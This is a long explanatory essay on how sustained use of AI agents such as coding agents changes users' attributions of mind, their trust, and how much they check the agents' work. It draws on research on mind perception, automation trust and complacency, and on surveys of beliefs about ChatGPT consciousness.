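# How sustained work with AI agents changes users' attributions of mind and trust

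## What mind attribution, trust and oversight mean, and how they are measured

An AI agent is an AI system that can answer questions and also use tools to act over several steps, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. People who work with one for months may change their minds about how clever it is, and some wonder whether it feels anything. They also settle into habits of checking its work closely or hardly at all. Researchers who study sustained use ask how these views and habits change, and whether the change leaves people better or worse at catching the agent's mistakes.

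The software developer Simon Willison (2026) defines coding agents as systems in which a language model writes code that tools then compile, run or test in a loop. A programmer in the first week with one of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, might use its Manual mode, for example. In that mode, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*, the program pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. At each of these requests, called permission prompts, the programmer reads the command and approves or refuses it. The finished work goes into a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before merging it into the project. In the first week, the programmer reads that line by line too.

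By the sixth month, the same programmer may have switched the prompts off and may only skim the pull request before checking whether the tests pass. The agent's record may justify this, or the programmer may have learned which jobs to give it, come to think of it as a colleague, or grown tired of answering the prompts.

Two developers have described reviewing their coding agents' work less closely over time. In October 2025, Willison (2025) was beginning to suspect that skilled use of coding agents included knowing when not to review every line closely, and found the thought deeply uncomfortable. Seven months later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) reported no longer reading every line even of production code. Willison compared this to how an engineer in a large company uses another team's image-resizing service without reading its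 source unless something breaks. Willison noted that the comparison is imperfect because a team has a reputation to lose and Claude Code does not. Willison also warned that each time an agent succeeds unwatched, it becomes easier to trust it at the wrong moment. Manton Reece (2026) described a similar drift between February and July 2026, towards skimming more and not reading unit tests.

Perceived competence rose in Willison's account, and reading declined in both. Neither account mentions feelings. Whether oversight got worse is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing several things that people usually group together as "trusting the AI".

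### Attributed intelligence and attributed feeling

Mind attribution is a person's judgement that something has mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Most current questionnaires derive from Gray, Gray and Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). The study used thirteen characters, including a frog, a family dog, a baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 pairs of characters on a single capacity, such as feeling pain. From 2,399 completed surveys, the researchers calculated each character's average score on each of 18 capacities. They then ran a principal components analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together and replaces them with a few underlying dimensions.

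Gray and colleagues found two dimensions, which they named Experience and Agency. The terms used below are attributed feeling and attributed intelligence, because "experience" also means practice with a tool and "agency" sounds like a property of agents. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, adapted the approach to ChatGPT. They asked people how capable they thought it was of each of twenty mental states, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

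| Dimension | Capacities in Gray and colleagues | Items for ChatGPT in Colombatto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed feeling ("Experience") | hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment, joy | admiration, enjoyment, fear, guilt, happiness, hope, passion, pleasure, relief, resentment |
| Attributed intelligence ("Agency") | self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication, thought | attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning, reasoning |

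The two dimensions are linked to different moral judgements. In the 2007 data, thinking that a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated more strongly with attributed intelligence (0.82) than with attributed feeling (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with attributed feeling (0.85) than with attributed intelligence (0.26).

The division between feeling and intelligence is not entirely clean. The first component accounted for 88% of the variance and the second for 8%. The analysis also compared thirteen very different characters, including a corpse and God, whereas a study of AI users usually compares different people's opinions of one machine. However, ratings of ChatGPT showed the same division when analysed across people. Consciousness does not belong clearly to either dimension. In the supplement to Gray and colleagues, it loads almost equally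 on both, 0.71 on feeling and 0.69 on intelligence, and Colombatto and colleagues asked about it separately.

Weisman and colleagues (2017) argued instead, from four studies, that people sort mental life into three groups of capacities, relating to the body, the heart and the mind, and that each group mixes items from both of the older dimensions. The number of dimensions remains unsettled, and some researchers still report one overall score for "mind". Such a score is hard to interpret because a rise in it could come from more than one perceived trait. In one experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), a general mind-perception measure correlated at 0.89 with perceived sentience and at 0.82 with perceived autonomy. Questionnaires can also miss attributions of mind because, as Banks and Li (2026) point out in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived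 AI Companionability*, people may respond to a machine as though it had a mind while interacting with it but deny believing that it has one when asked.

Perceived competence is the user's separate judgement of how well the system does a given kind of task. A programmer can believe that an agent plans, remembers and reasons, and still think it is very bad at database migrations. People can also trust a calculator's sums without believing that it thinks. Researchers therefore have to measure competence separately, or they will mistake improvements in a product for signs that users attribute more mind to it. *Perceived AGI* (2026) proposes running all the versions under comparison on the same underlying model and accounting for both measured performance and rated competence in the analysis.

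### Trust, reliance, deference and oversight

The standard definition of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on cockpits, ships and factories. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output or letting its actions stand. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about the machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and that intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand can all break this sequence, so trust influences reliance but does not determine it.

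A user who distrusts an agent may still approve everything it asks to do. For example, a programmer facing a deadline and dozens of prompts may think the agent careless but approve each command because reading them all would take too long. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, notes that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Convenience can also lead people to rely on a source they trust less. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more but relied on AI because it was available at any hour and let them make mistakes in private.

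Deference is narrower than reliance. It means giving up one's own judgement for the system's when the two differ, so it can occur only where the user had a judgement to give up. In the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's, and then chose whether to change their own. Only switching after a disagreement counts as deference. Stated trust in the advice and the rate of taking it had a correlation of only 0.58, so both are worth measuring. A programmer defers to a coding agent when they would have structured a module differently but let the agent's structure stand. A programmer who accepts code in a language they cannot read is relying on the agent but not deferring to it.

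Oversight is whatever a person does to notice and stop an agent's mistakes, including approving, watching, interrupting, testing and reviewing. A person can trust an agent highly and still oversee it closely. For example, a programmer who thinks very well of an agent may run the full test suite on every change because the project requires everyone to. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) likewise treats checking as a routine that need not express suspicion. Reading less of an agent's code also does not always mean less oversight. Willison argued in August 2026 that reviewing every line is only one way to verify a change and has never been the most effective one.

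Oversight is also hard to measure with a single number. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users could reach that rate by reading each command and finding it harmless, or by approving prompts without reading them. Product changes also complicate comparisons over time. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions for most individual and team subscribers in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions and the routine prompts no longer appear. A user may therefore have stopped answering prompts that month without any change in their views.

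Questionnaires can separate these attitudes more finely than logs do. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated their trust, how much supervision the agent had needed, how much they wanted it to ask before acting, and how much they wanted to check the result. The distinction between the last two matters whenever an action is irreversible. Checking afterwards is enough for a search through one's own files, but it cannot undo an email that has already reached a professor.

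### Calibration

Lee and See define calibration as how closely a person's trust in a machine matches what the machine can do. Overtrust, which is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, leads to misuse, while distrust, which is trust that falls short of it, leads people to neglect a tool that would have helped them.

A user's trust can be accurate on average but poorly calibrated for individual tasks. Suppose an agent gets 95% of interface changes right and 65% of database changes, and a programmer gives it equal numbers of each. A programmer who expects it to succeed 80% of the time on both is right about the overall rate, but underestimates it by 15 percentage points on interface changes and overestimates it by 15 on database changes. They will check the interface changes too much and the database changes too little. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes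 levels of capability. Resolution is poor when large differences in reliability produce only small differences in trust. Trust that varies with the agent's tone has no resolution unless the tone tracks the quality of the work.

Specificity is how narrowly trust applies to parts of a system or periods of time. With high functional specificity, a person trusts a system's functions to different degrees instead of trusting or distrusting the whole system. With high temporal specificity, their trust changes as the system does, which matters for AI products because companies keep changing them. According to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), three engineering missteps lowered Claude Code's quality for seven weeks before Anthropic explained why, and users meanwhile assumed the fault was their own. A developer who based their trust on the previous six months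 would have overtrusted Claude Code during those weeks, even if that trust had been justified before.

Checking has a calibration of its own, and it depends on stakes as well as reliability. As a rough rule, a check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the work contains an error, *d* the chance that the check finds it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of checking. Take a five-minute review that catches half of all errors, where a missed error costs three hours. If one change in ten is faulty, the review saves nine minutes on average and is worth doing. If the agent improves until one change in a hundred is faulty, the review saves under a minute and the programmer is right to drop it. But if a missed error would cost a hundred hours of repairing customers' data, the same review at the same low error rate saves half an hour. A fall in checking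 over six months is therefore no proof of complacency, which means a fall that follows from routine success and goes further than the reliability justifies. To tell the two apart a researcher needs the error rate and the stakes, and usage records seldom contain either.

Scoring a user's judgement of an agent requires something to compare it with. For perceived competence, researchers can ask a user how often the agent will succeed at a kind of task, then have the agent try a hundred times and count the successes. Successes are harder to count in real projects than in a laboratory, since some bugs surface only months later, but there is still a correct answer. Parts of attributed intelligence can be tested in the same way. It is easy to find out whether an agent remembers yesterday's session, but whether it "considers" things depends on what one means by the word.

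There is no accepted test of whether an AI system has feelings, so researchers cannot check users' judgements about them for accuracy. Butlin (2026), in *Consciousness and AI*, explains why the usual tests fail. Doctors and biologists look for consciousness in brain recordings or behaviour, but an AI system has no brain to record, and its behaviour may arise very differently from the human behaviour it resembles, especially when developers have trained it to imitate people. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) develops another method, which looks inside the system for features that neuroscientific theories associate with consciousness. The results are evidence for adjusting one's credence, with no threshold at which a system counts as conscious. Some philosophers hold that for certain systems there may be no fact of the matter. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming finds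 confident denial and confident affirmation equally dubious (Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*). If a user's rating of an agent's feelings rises from 5 to 20 on a hundred-point scale, researchers can report the rise and examine what else changed with it, but they cannot say whether the user has become more or less accurate. Attributed feeling matters for calibration only if it leads people to trust or check an agent more or less than its work deserves.

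### Three links and the evidence for them

The path from sustained use to oversight can be divided into three steps: use changes what people attribute to an agent, those attributions change how much people trust and defer to it, and trust changes how they check its work.

Researchers study the link between use and mind attribution with surveys that compare frequent and infrequent users, and with experiments that assign people to repeated sessions and ask the same questions before and after. The surveys are larger, but they cannot show whether use changes attribution or the reverse, because people who already think a tool is intelligent may use it more. The experiments can show whether use changes attribution, but many of the longest ones used conversational chatbots, which give people different things to judge than a program that edits files.

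Studies test whether attributions of mind alter trust in two ways. Some measure attributions and advice-taking in the same people and look for a correlation, as Colombatto and colleagues did. Others try to change the attribution first. Banks and Li told some participants that a companion chatbot's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion" and told others that it had neither. They measured how companionable the chatbot seemed, whereas advice-taking studies typically ask people to accept or reject an answer. Neither measure closely resembles deciding whether to approve a command that deletes a directory.

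Researchers can measure checking through logs of approvals and interruptions and the review history of pull requests, or by planting a mistake and seeing who catches it. These measures don't capture the attitudes behind the behavior. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes a similar limit in conversation records, which show what users type next but leave their private beliefs largely unobserved. Researchers can ask about beliefs in interviews, but these cover small numbers of people, who may misjudge their own habits. Much of the worry about complacency comes from older research on trust and reliance, but *Verification Without Distrust* points out that this research had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use.

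The three links may also be the wrong explanation, or only one of several. In Willison's account, repeated success leads to a belief in the agent's competence, which leads to less reading, and feeling is not mentioned. Fatigue with prompts would also reduce reading, without any change in perceived competence. Since few studies measure more than one link, a rise in attributed intelligence among one group of chatbot users cannot be treated as the cause of a fall in checking among a different group of programmers.

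## What theories predict when people use an AI agent for months

Most theories that researchers apply to long-term use of AI agents predate these agents. Psychologists and engineers developed the theories of trust and complacency for process plants, cockpits and cars, and the main accounts of why people see minds in machines come from social psychology and philosophy. The theories make conflicting predictions about the effects of months of use, and none specifies how much users should check an agent's work.

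### How trust might grow

In 1994 the human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir applied a model of trust in close relationships between people to machines. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) describes the model's three elements. Predictability is how consistently the machine acts in a given situation. Dependability is how far the user can rely on the machine as a whole. Faith is the expectation that it will also perform in future situations, beyond anything its past behaviour has shown. Muir expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. A programmer would first notice that a coding agent always runs the tests, then come to regard it as dependable, and eventually give it a kind of task it had never done. If Muir is right, people who use an agent for months will come to trust it beyond what they have seen it do.

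Muir and Neville Moray tested the idea in 1996 with a simulated milk pasteurising plant, where operators could run the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. They found the reverse of the proposed order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, then predictability. Lee repeated the experiment with twelve students on a reprogrammed plant, and later with engineering students, and found neither order, because dependability was the best predictor at the start and at most points afterwards. A driving simulator study had a similar result. These studies followed small groups learning an unfamiliar simulator over a few sessions, so they are weak evidence about months of work with an agent, but they are reason enough not to assume that trust passes through fixed stages.

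Hoff and Bashir based their model on experiments published between 2002 and 2013. It divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust shifts with workload, risk and mood. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Before first use, it depends on the system's reputation and the person's experience with similar products. Afterwards, it keeps changing as the person sees how the system performs. If the model is right, two programmers who start with opposite opinions of an agent should move closer together if they see it do the same work, and their trust should fall if its work gets worse.

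The evidence is less clear on how far trust recovers after a failure. Lee describes a 1992 experiment in which operators regained some trust after a fault but never reached the earlier level. In *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), by contrast, drivers of a highly automated car lost trust only briefly when the car prompted them to take over, and their trust kept rising as the car drove without errors. Timing also matters, since early errors reduce both trust and use. A programmer whose agent wrecks a repository in the first week may stop using the agent, so people still using one after six months are partly those who had a good start.

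### Attention that moves elsewhere

Theories of complacency attribute reduced checking to where people direct their attention, so checking can fall while stated trust stays the same. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. They attend less to the automated task because it has been going well. The review explains automation bias in much the same way. People with a decision aid rely on its output instead of looking for themselves, so they miss problems it does not flag or follow its advice against available evidence. Experts do this as well as novices, and practice alone does not prevent it.

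Lee and See describe an extreme case. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

The theory predicts that people who have used an agent for months will check its work less after long runs without errors, and that their checking will fall most when they are busiest. A programmer supervising four agents while writing code by hand is in roughly the position of the operators in these experiments. Steady reliability should weaken checking further, because people monitor a machine less well when its reliability is constant than when it varies. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this effect in a computer simulation of an operator, and also shows that complacency falls when the operator gets control back from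 time to time.

Moray later objected that researchers diagnose complacency too readily. Even an operator who checks every instrument at the optimal rate will be looking elsewhere when some faults occur, so a missed fault isn't enough to show complacency. Researchers must show that the operator checked less often than was optimal.

### Whether the mind fades with familiarity

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism in 2007. The first factor is knowledge. People know much more about being human than about being a machine, so they first interpret complicated behaviour in human terms, then correct that interpretation as they learn what the thing is like. The other two factors are motives. People anthropomorphise more when they strongly want to understand or predict something, and when they lack company.

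Better knowledge of an agent should therefore make users see less of a mind in it. A new user whose agent ignores an instruction may think it is being stubborn. After a few months, the same user may know that the instruction had dropped out of the limited text the model can process at once. But someone can talk to an agent every day for a year and learn only what it is like to talk to. If the agent remains unpredictable, users also keep wanting to explain its behavior, and a person who works alone with it all day may have the social motive too. So the theory makes a much less clear prediction about hours of use than about knowledge.

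The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the intentional stance leads to a different prediction. Dennett observed that people can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from what its makers designed it to do, or by asking what it ought to believe and want and assuming that it will act accordingly. He called the last strategy the intentional stance. People playing against a chess computer predict its next move by assuming that it wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen, not by studying its voltages or its program. They keep making this assumption because it works, and understanding the program does not give them a better method to use during the game.

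By the same reasoning, a programmer will go on thinking "it believes the config file is in the root directory" for as long as that thought helps them predict what the agent does next. Months of use might even strengthen the habit, because the programmer gets better at it. Dennett did not consider this a mistake, because he held that a system really does have beliefs if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and widely. Since the argument covers beliefs and goals, it predicts that users will keep attributing intelligence to the agent. It predicts little about whether they will attribute feelings, because it gives no comparable reason to attribute pain or joy to a coding agent when those words seldom help to predict an edit.

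Others suspect that repeated use makes people see more of a mind, perhaps suddenly. In *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Andreea Zaman and Scott Hale propose an experiment to look for a tipping point, a session after which ratings of a partner's mind jump instead of drifting. Participants would debate civic issues over five sessions with either an AI or a trained person following a script, without knowing which. The researchers would turn the AI's memory of past sessions on or off and make it agreeable or disagreeable. They expect the jump to come earlier for people who feel that their partner is tracking and adapting to their views. Zaman and Hale had only proposed the study, which concerns conversation, but many coding agents also keep notes between sessions and tend to agree with their users.

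### Where the predictions conflict

Theories of mind attribution make different predictions about a programmer who uses an AI agent daily for a year and takes a course on how language models work halfway through. The three-factor theory predicts that the programmer will attribute less mind to the agent after the course. The intentional stance predicts that the programmer will talk about the agent's beliefs and goals about as much as before, except where the course taught a better way to predict what it does. Zaman and Hale's hypothesis predicts that memory and agreeableness will matter more than the course or the number of sessions. All three could be partly right, since the programmer might stop saying "it wants to please me" but still say "it thinks the tests passed."

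Theories of trust disagree about whether it broadens or narrows with use. In Muir's account, trust spreads as it grows, from particular acts to the whole machine and then to situations nobody has tried. But learned trust could also narrow, as when a programmer finds out that the agent is good at interfaces and bad at migrations. Pochampally and colleagues found that students trusted an agent with some tasks more than others. Sending an email to a professor got the lowest trust rating (3.10 out of 5) and the highest rating for wanting the agent to ask first (4.65). Those students were new to delegating work to agents, so their ratings cannot show whether months of use would widen trust or narrow it further.

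The theories also differ on what makes users check an agent's work. If learned trust governs checking, users should check more after their opinion of the agent drops, but if attention governs it, they might check no more than before because they are busy. Some users may also care less about accuracy than either theory supposes. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily chatbot users often gave perceived gains in agency more weight than accuracy.

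### When less checking is rational

None of this settles whether a fall in checking is a mistake. The rule of thumb for that, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, comes from comparing two expected costs. Without a check, a change costs the user *pL* on average, the chance of an error times the loss. With a check, the user pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the check misses, which comes to *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check is cheaper when

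*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *c* < *pdL*.

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes contain an error, each missed error wastes ten hours, and a review catches 60% of errors. Reviewing a change then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 600 = 7.2 minutes, before subtracting the time the review takes. If a better agent makes errors in only 0.5% of changes, the same review saves 1.8 minutes. A programmer who was right to spend five minutes reviewing each change should therefore stop doing so after switching to the better agent.

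| Error rate | Missed error costs 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43 seconds | 7.2 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 0.5% | 11 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 18 minutes |

*Longest review worth making, if it catches 60% of errors*

People can also choose how long to read, and they usually find the most errors in the first few minutes. Suppose reading for *t* minutes catches a share 1 − e^(−*t*/5) of errors, so five minutes catches 63%. If a missed error loses ten hours, the best reading time is about 4.4 minutes at a 2% error rate. At 0.5% it is zero, because even the first minute of reading saves only about half a minute of expected loss. Under these assumptions, going from careful reading to none is the right response once the error rate falls below about 0.8%, though it may look as if the user has stopped caring.

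The loss is the hardest quantity to estimate, and it can grow as the user delegates more. According to a NASA presentation on automation failures, when a machine does more of a job, people gain more while it works properly but have worse problems when it fails, partly because they no longer know what is going on. A programmer who has not read the code for three months will need longer to repair it. The catch rate can also fall, since people tend to miss more errors during a long session of monitoring. That lowers the value of each check, and the sensible response may be a better check, such as an automated test, rather than more reading or none.

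### What a run of successes proves

The programmer has to infer the agent's true error rate, mostly from its record. If the agent has a constant error rate *p* and its jobs are independent, the chance of *n* clean outcomes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that still has a one-in-twenty chance of producing such a run. This upper bound is approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After fifty clean outcomes, it is about 6%.

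An agent that breaks one change in twenty would still produce fifty good results in a row about 8% of the time. That error rate is pessimistic, though, and a programmer weighing average time lost should use a best estimate. Someone who began by treating every error rate as equally likely would now estimate about 1.9%. If a broken change wastes ten hours and review catches 60% of such changes, that estimate justifies almost seven minutes of review per change, so a five-minute review is still worthwhile after fifty successes. A programmer who knows how the agent has done for thousands of other people can reasonably stop reviewing sooner.

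The calculation also assumes that the outcomes really were clean. If the programmer reviewed all fifty changes with a 60% catch rate and found nothing, the 6% bound covers only errors the review would have caught, and the bound on all errors is about 10%. If the programmer approved the changes without looking and nothing has gone wrong so far, the record is even weaker evidence.

A user's own experience with permission prompts falls far short of proving that it is safe to stop reading them. Suppose reading a command takes ten seconds and catches 60% of destructive ones, and a destructive command would destroy a hundred hours of work. Reading is then worthwhile unless fewer than about one command in 21,600 is destructive. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that level, a user would need to see around 65,000 harmless commands in a row, which would take more than five working years at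 fifty prompts a day. No individual learns from approvals alone that an agent is this safe. Confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a sandbox that limits what a command can touch, backups that reduce the loss, or data pooled from many users. Without any of these, a user who stops reading prompts after a good month lacks the evidence to justify it, even if the agent turns out to be safe.

### Errors that nobody sees

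A programmer who checks less also learns less about the agent, because many errors are found only in review. This censored feedback can make an agent seem to improve when it has not. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 40 of them faulty. The programmer catches 60% of the errors in the changes he or she reviews, and 5% of the errors not caught in review cause visible trouble later. If the programmer reviews every change, about 25 errors come to his or her attention, 24 in review and one through the trouble it causes. If the programmer reviews only one change in ten, the total falls to about four. The apparent error rate drops from 2.5% to 0.4%, although the agent has not changed.

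The lower figure then seems to justify even less checking. One way out of the loop is to count errors per change reviewed, which gives a roughly correct error rate as long as the programmer picks those changes at random. Most programmers instead review whatever looks suspicious, so they never find out how often the other changes go wrong. Reviewing a small random sample, say one change in twenty, would keep some unbiased evidence coming in. Many of those reviews look wasteful if the programmer weighs only the effort of checking a change against the harm of missing an error in it. But the programmer also learns from each review how far to trust later changes, which is most useful early on and after the agent itself changes.

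Distrust can sustain itself in the same way. Someone who refuses to let an agent work on the database will never see it succeed there, and may keep refusing long after it has become good enough.

### An agent that keeps changing

Unlike pasteurising plants, which stay roughly the same between sessions, AI agents change because companies replace the underlying model every few months and alter the surrounding software more often. A user may therefore trust an agent because of the reliability of an earlier version that no longer exists.

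A new model is usually better than the one it replaces, so rising trust can be correct and an old record can make people too cautious. Imagine a programmer who has carefully tracked 300 changes from one model, 4% of them faulty, and then 100 from its successor, 1% of them faulty. For a ten-hour loss, the pooled error rate of 3.25% justifies reviews of nearly twelve minutes, while the current model's rate justifies less than four. A researcher who saw this programmer cut review times by two-thirds after the upgrade might wrongly attribute this to complacency.

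But discarding old data limits how confident the programmer can become in a model. If a new model arrives every three months and the programmer can properly verify 100 changes in that time, even a perfect record leaves a 95% upper bound of 3% on each model's error rate. Years of use don't lower that bound unless the programmer assumes that each new model is at least as good as the last. That assumption is fair on average, but it can be wrong for a particular kind of task or for a few weeks, as it was when engineering missteps lowered Claude Code's quality.

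As agents improve, users also give them larger jobs with more at stake, so the error rate per job may hardly change, and each error may do more damage. For example, a programmer might spend two minutes reviewing a whole feature, as they once did for a small edit, even though the feature needs more checking.

### Telling justified delegation from complacency

Falling review times are consistent with every theory here, so an audit of work that users accepted unread would be more informative. Researchers would have independent reviewers thoroughly check a random sample of those changes and estimate how much time the errors would waste. Suppose a five-minute review by the user catches 60% of errors that waste ten hours. If 2 of 400 unread changes contained such an error, reviewing would have saved an average of 1.8 minutes per change, and the users were right to skip it. If 12 did, reviewing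 would have saved nearly 11 minutes per change, and they should have kept doing it. No feasible sample would be large enough to measure rare and very large losses, so researchers would have to ask instead whether the users had other protection against them.

Users can pass such an audit by luck if they stopped reading out of boredom just as the agent improved. To rule that out, researchers need to see how much users check when the agent's reliability changes. Users whose delegation is justified should check more after a bad update, or on a type of task where the agent has begun to fail. For complacent users, the amount of checking would depend on how long the agent last went without errors. The two groups may also differ in which reviews they drop first. A user who delegates sensibly will stop reviewing minor, reversible edits long before database migrations, while a complacent one may stop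 reviewing both at the same time.

The complacency theory predicts that people check less when they are busy, but a busy person's time is also worth more, which raises *c* and makes some of the fall rational. Less checking is therefore not clear evidence of complacency. To separate the two explanations, researchers could plant small and large errors and compare busy periods with quiet ones. Users who were checking selectively would miss more small errors when busy but still catch the large ones, while inattentive users would miss both at the same higher rate.

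Researchers could test whether attributing a mind to an agent changes how users check its work. They could vary how the agent talks, for example by having it express doubt or pride, while keeping its tasks and error rate the same.

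## Surveys of frequent and infrequent users

In the best-known survey comparing frequent and infrequent users, people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to think it was conscious. A larger sample a year later did not show this pattern. Surveys of programmers cover something closer to work with agents, but they mostly measure trust and liking, and seldom whether users attribute a mind to the AI.

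### Using ChatGPT and thinking it conscious

*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reports a July 2023 survey that asked 300 US adults whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences. They answered on a hundred-point scale, where 1 meant that ChatGPT clearly had no conscious experiences and 100 meant that it clearly had them. A third chose 1, the other 67% chose a higher number, and the average was 25.56. The announcement from the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, emphasised that people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. That relation could be real but small, because in a sample of 300 a correlation of about 0.11 passes the usual test of significance while accounting for roughly 1% of the differences between people.

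*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this finding in a discussion of how people see minds in these systems. But the finding describes people in the first year of ChatGPT, and the research group that reported it has since collected data that don't fit it well.

In July and August 2024, Colombatto and colleagues put the same question to 410 US adults in their study of advice-taking. This time, 43% chose 1, up from 33%, and the average fell to 21.51. Chance alone would produce a gap in denial that large about one time in a hundred. Meanwhile, AI use had spread. The share of programmers using AI tools, for example, rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), a look back at the question-and-answer site's annual survey.

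The average rating fell by four points, but it should have risen as more people became frequent users if using ChatGPT makes people see more consciousness in it. For example, if frequent users gave an average rating of 30 and everyone else gave 20, the overall average would rise from 22 to 24 as frequent users grew from a fifth of the population to two-fifths. Something else, such as news coverage or a better understanding of the technology, may have lowered everyone's ratings. The people who took up ChatGPT later may also have been more sceptical than the early enthusiasts, or use may never have raised the ratings.

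The 2024 data slightly support the last two explanations, because the correlation with chatbot use had disappeared. Respondents reported their use on an eight-step scale from "never" to "more than once a day". Each step up was associated with a consciousness rating only 0.3 points higher, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error allows for a difference of about 11 points between people who never used chatbots and people who used them more than once a day, so a modest relation may exist. Use of companion apps such as Replika and Character AI, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, had a much stronger relation, at 4.5 points per step. The analysis considered the different kinds of AI use together, so the chatbot figure compares people who used companion apps equally often. If many heavy users of ChatGPT in 2023 also often used companion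 apps, that could explain why the earlier survey found a relation and the later one did not.

### Was the fall real?

Unlike the 2023 respondents, the 2024 participants also did the advice task, half of them before rating ChatGPT and half afterwards. Those who did the task first gave an average rating of 24.18, against 18.71 for those who rated ChatGPT first, although a Bayesian analysis found no good evidence of a real difference. The first group's average was higher even though ChatGPT's supposed advice in the task was often wrong, which might have made it look less like a mind. The people who rated first are the better match for the 2023 respondents because they had not yet done the task, and comparing only these two groups gives a larger fall, of nearly seven points.

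The task may also have affected the comparison by changing who stayed in the sample. Colombatto and colleagues dropped 82 of their 500 participants for failing too many attention questions during the advice task. The 2023 survey had no such task, so it could not have screened people this way. Careless respondents will seldom choose exactly 1 on a hundred-point scale, so removing them raises the share who deny consciousness outright. In the extreme case, if all 82 would have chosen a number above 1, keeping them would have put the share of deniers at 36%, close to the original 33%.

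Colombatto and colleagues suspect that differences between the samples caused the fall, and doubt that use makes people attribute less consciousness, partly because the 2023 survey linked use to higher ratings. That reason is weak because their newer sample shows no such link for chatbots. But they are right that surveying two separate groups cannot show how anyone's opinion changed.

The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey repeats its questions with representative samples of Americans. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that respondents attributed more mind to AI in 2023 than in 2021. ChatGPT came out between those dates, so the rise could reflect more capable systems, more publicity or more use. The questions were also about AI in general rather than one product.

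### A rating above the minimum

The 67% figure includes everyone who chose 2 or more, so it groups people who are almost certain that ChatGPT has no experiences with people who are convinced that it does. In the 2024 sample, where 57% chose a rating above the minimum, the median rating was 6, so half of the respondents were at or very near the bottom of the scale.

Fewer people answer yes when the question is stricter. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports that 19% of Americans in the 2023 edition of the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey said that some existing AI was already sentient. That question used a different word and covered all AI systems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the broader coverage should have made a yes more likely. Many people also think that AI may become conscious later. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), the public's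 median estimate was a 50% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2050. Someone with that expectation might reasonably give today's ChatGPT a 5 without believing that it feels anything.

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, mentions a second survey, from 2025, in which a majority also called ChatGPT conscious, but questions what such answers mean. Peters lists ten attitudes that could explain someone saying "ChatGPT is conscious", from strategic pretence through acceptance for practical purposes to firm belief and delusion. Some respondents may give the answer they think the researcher expects. Others may be expressing enthusiasm for the technology, much as partisans sometimes support their side by endorsing claims they do not believe. People who enjoy treating a chatbot as conscious may only be imagining that it is, as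 they might with a cartoon character.

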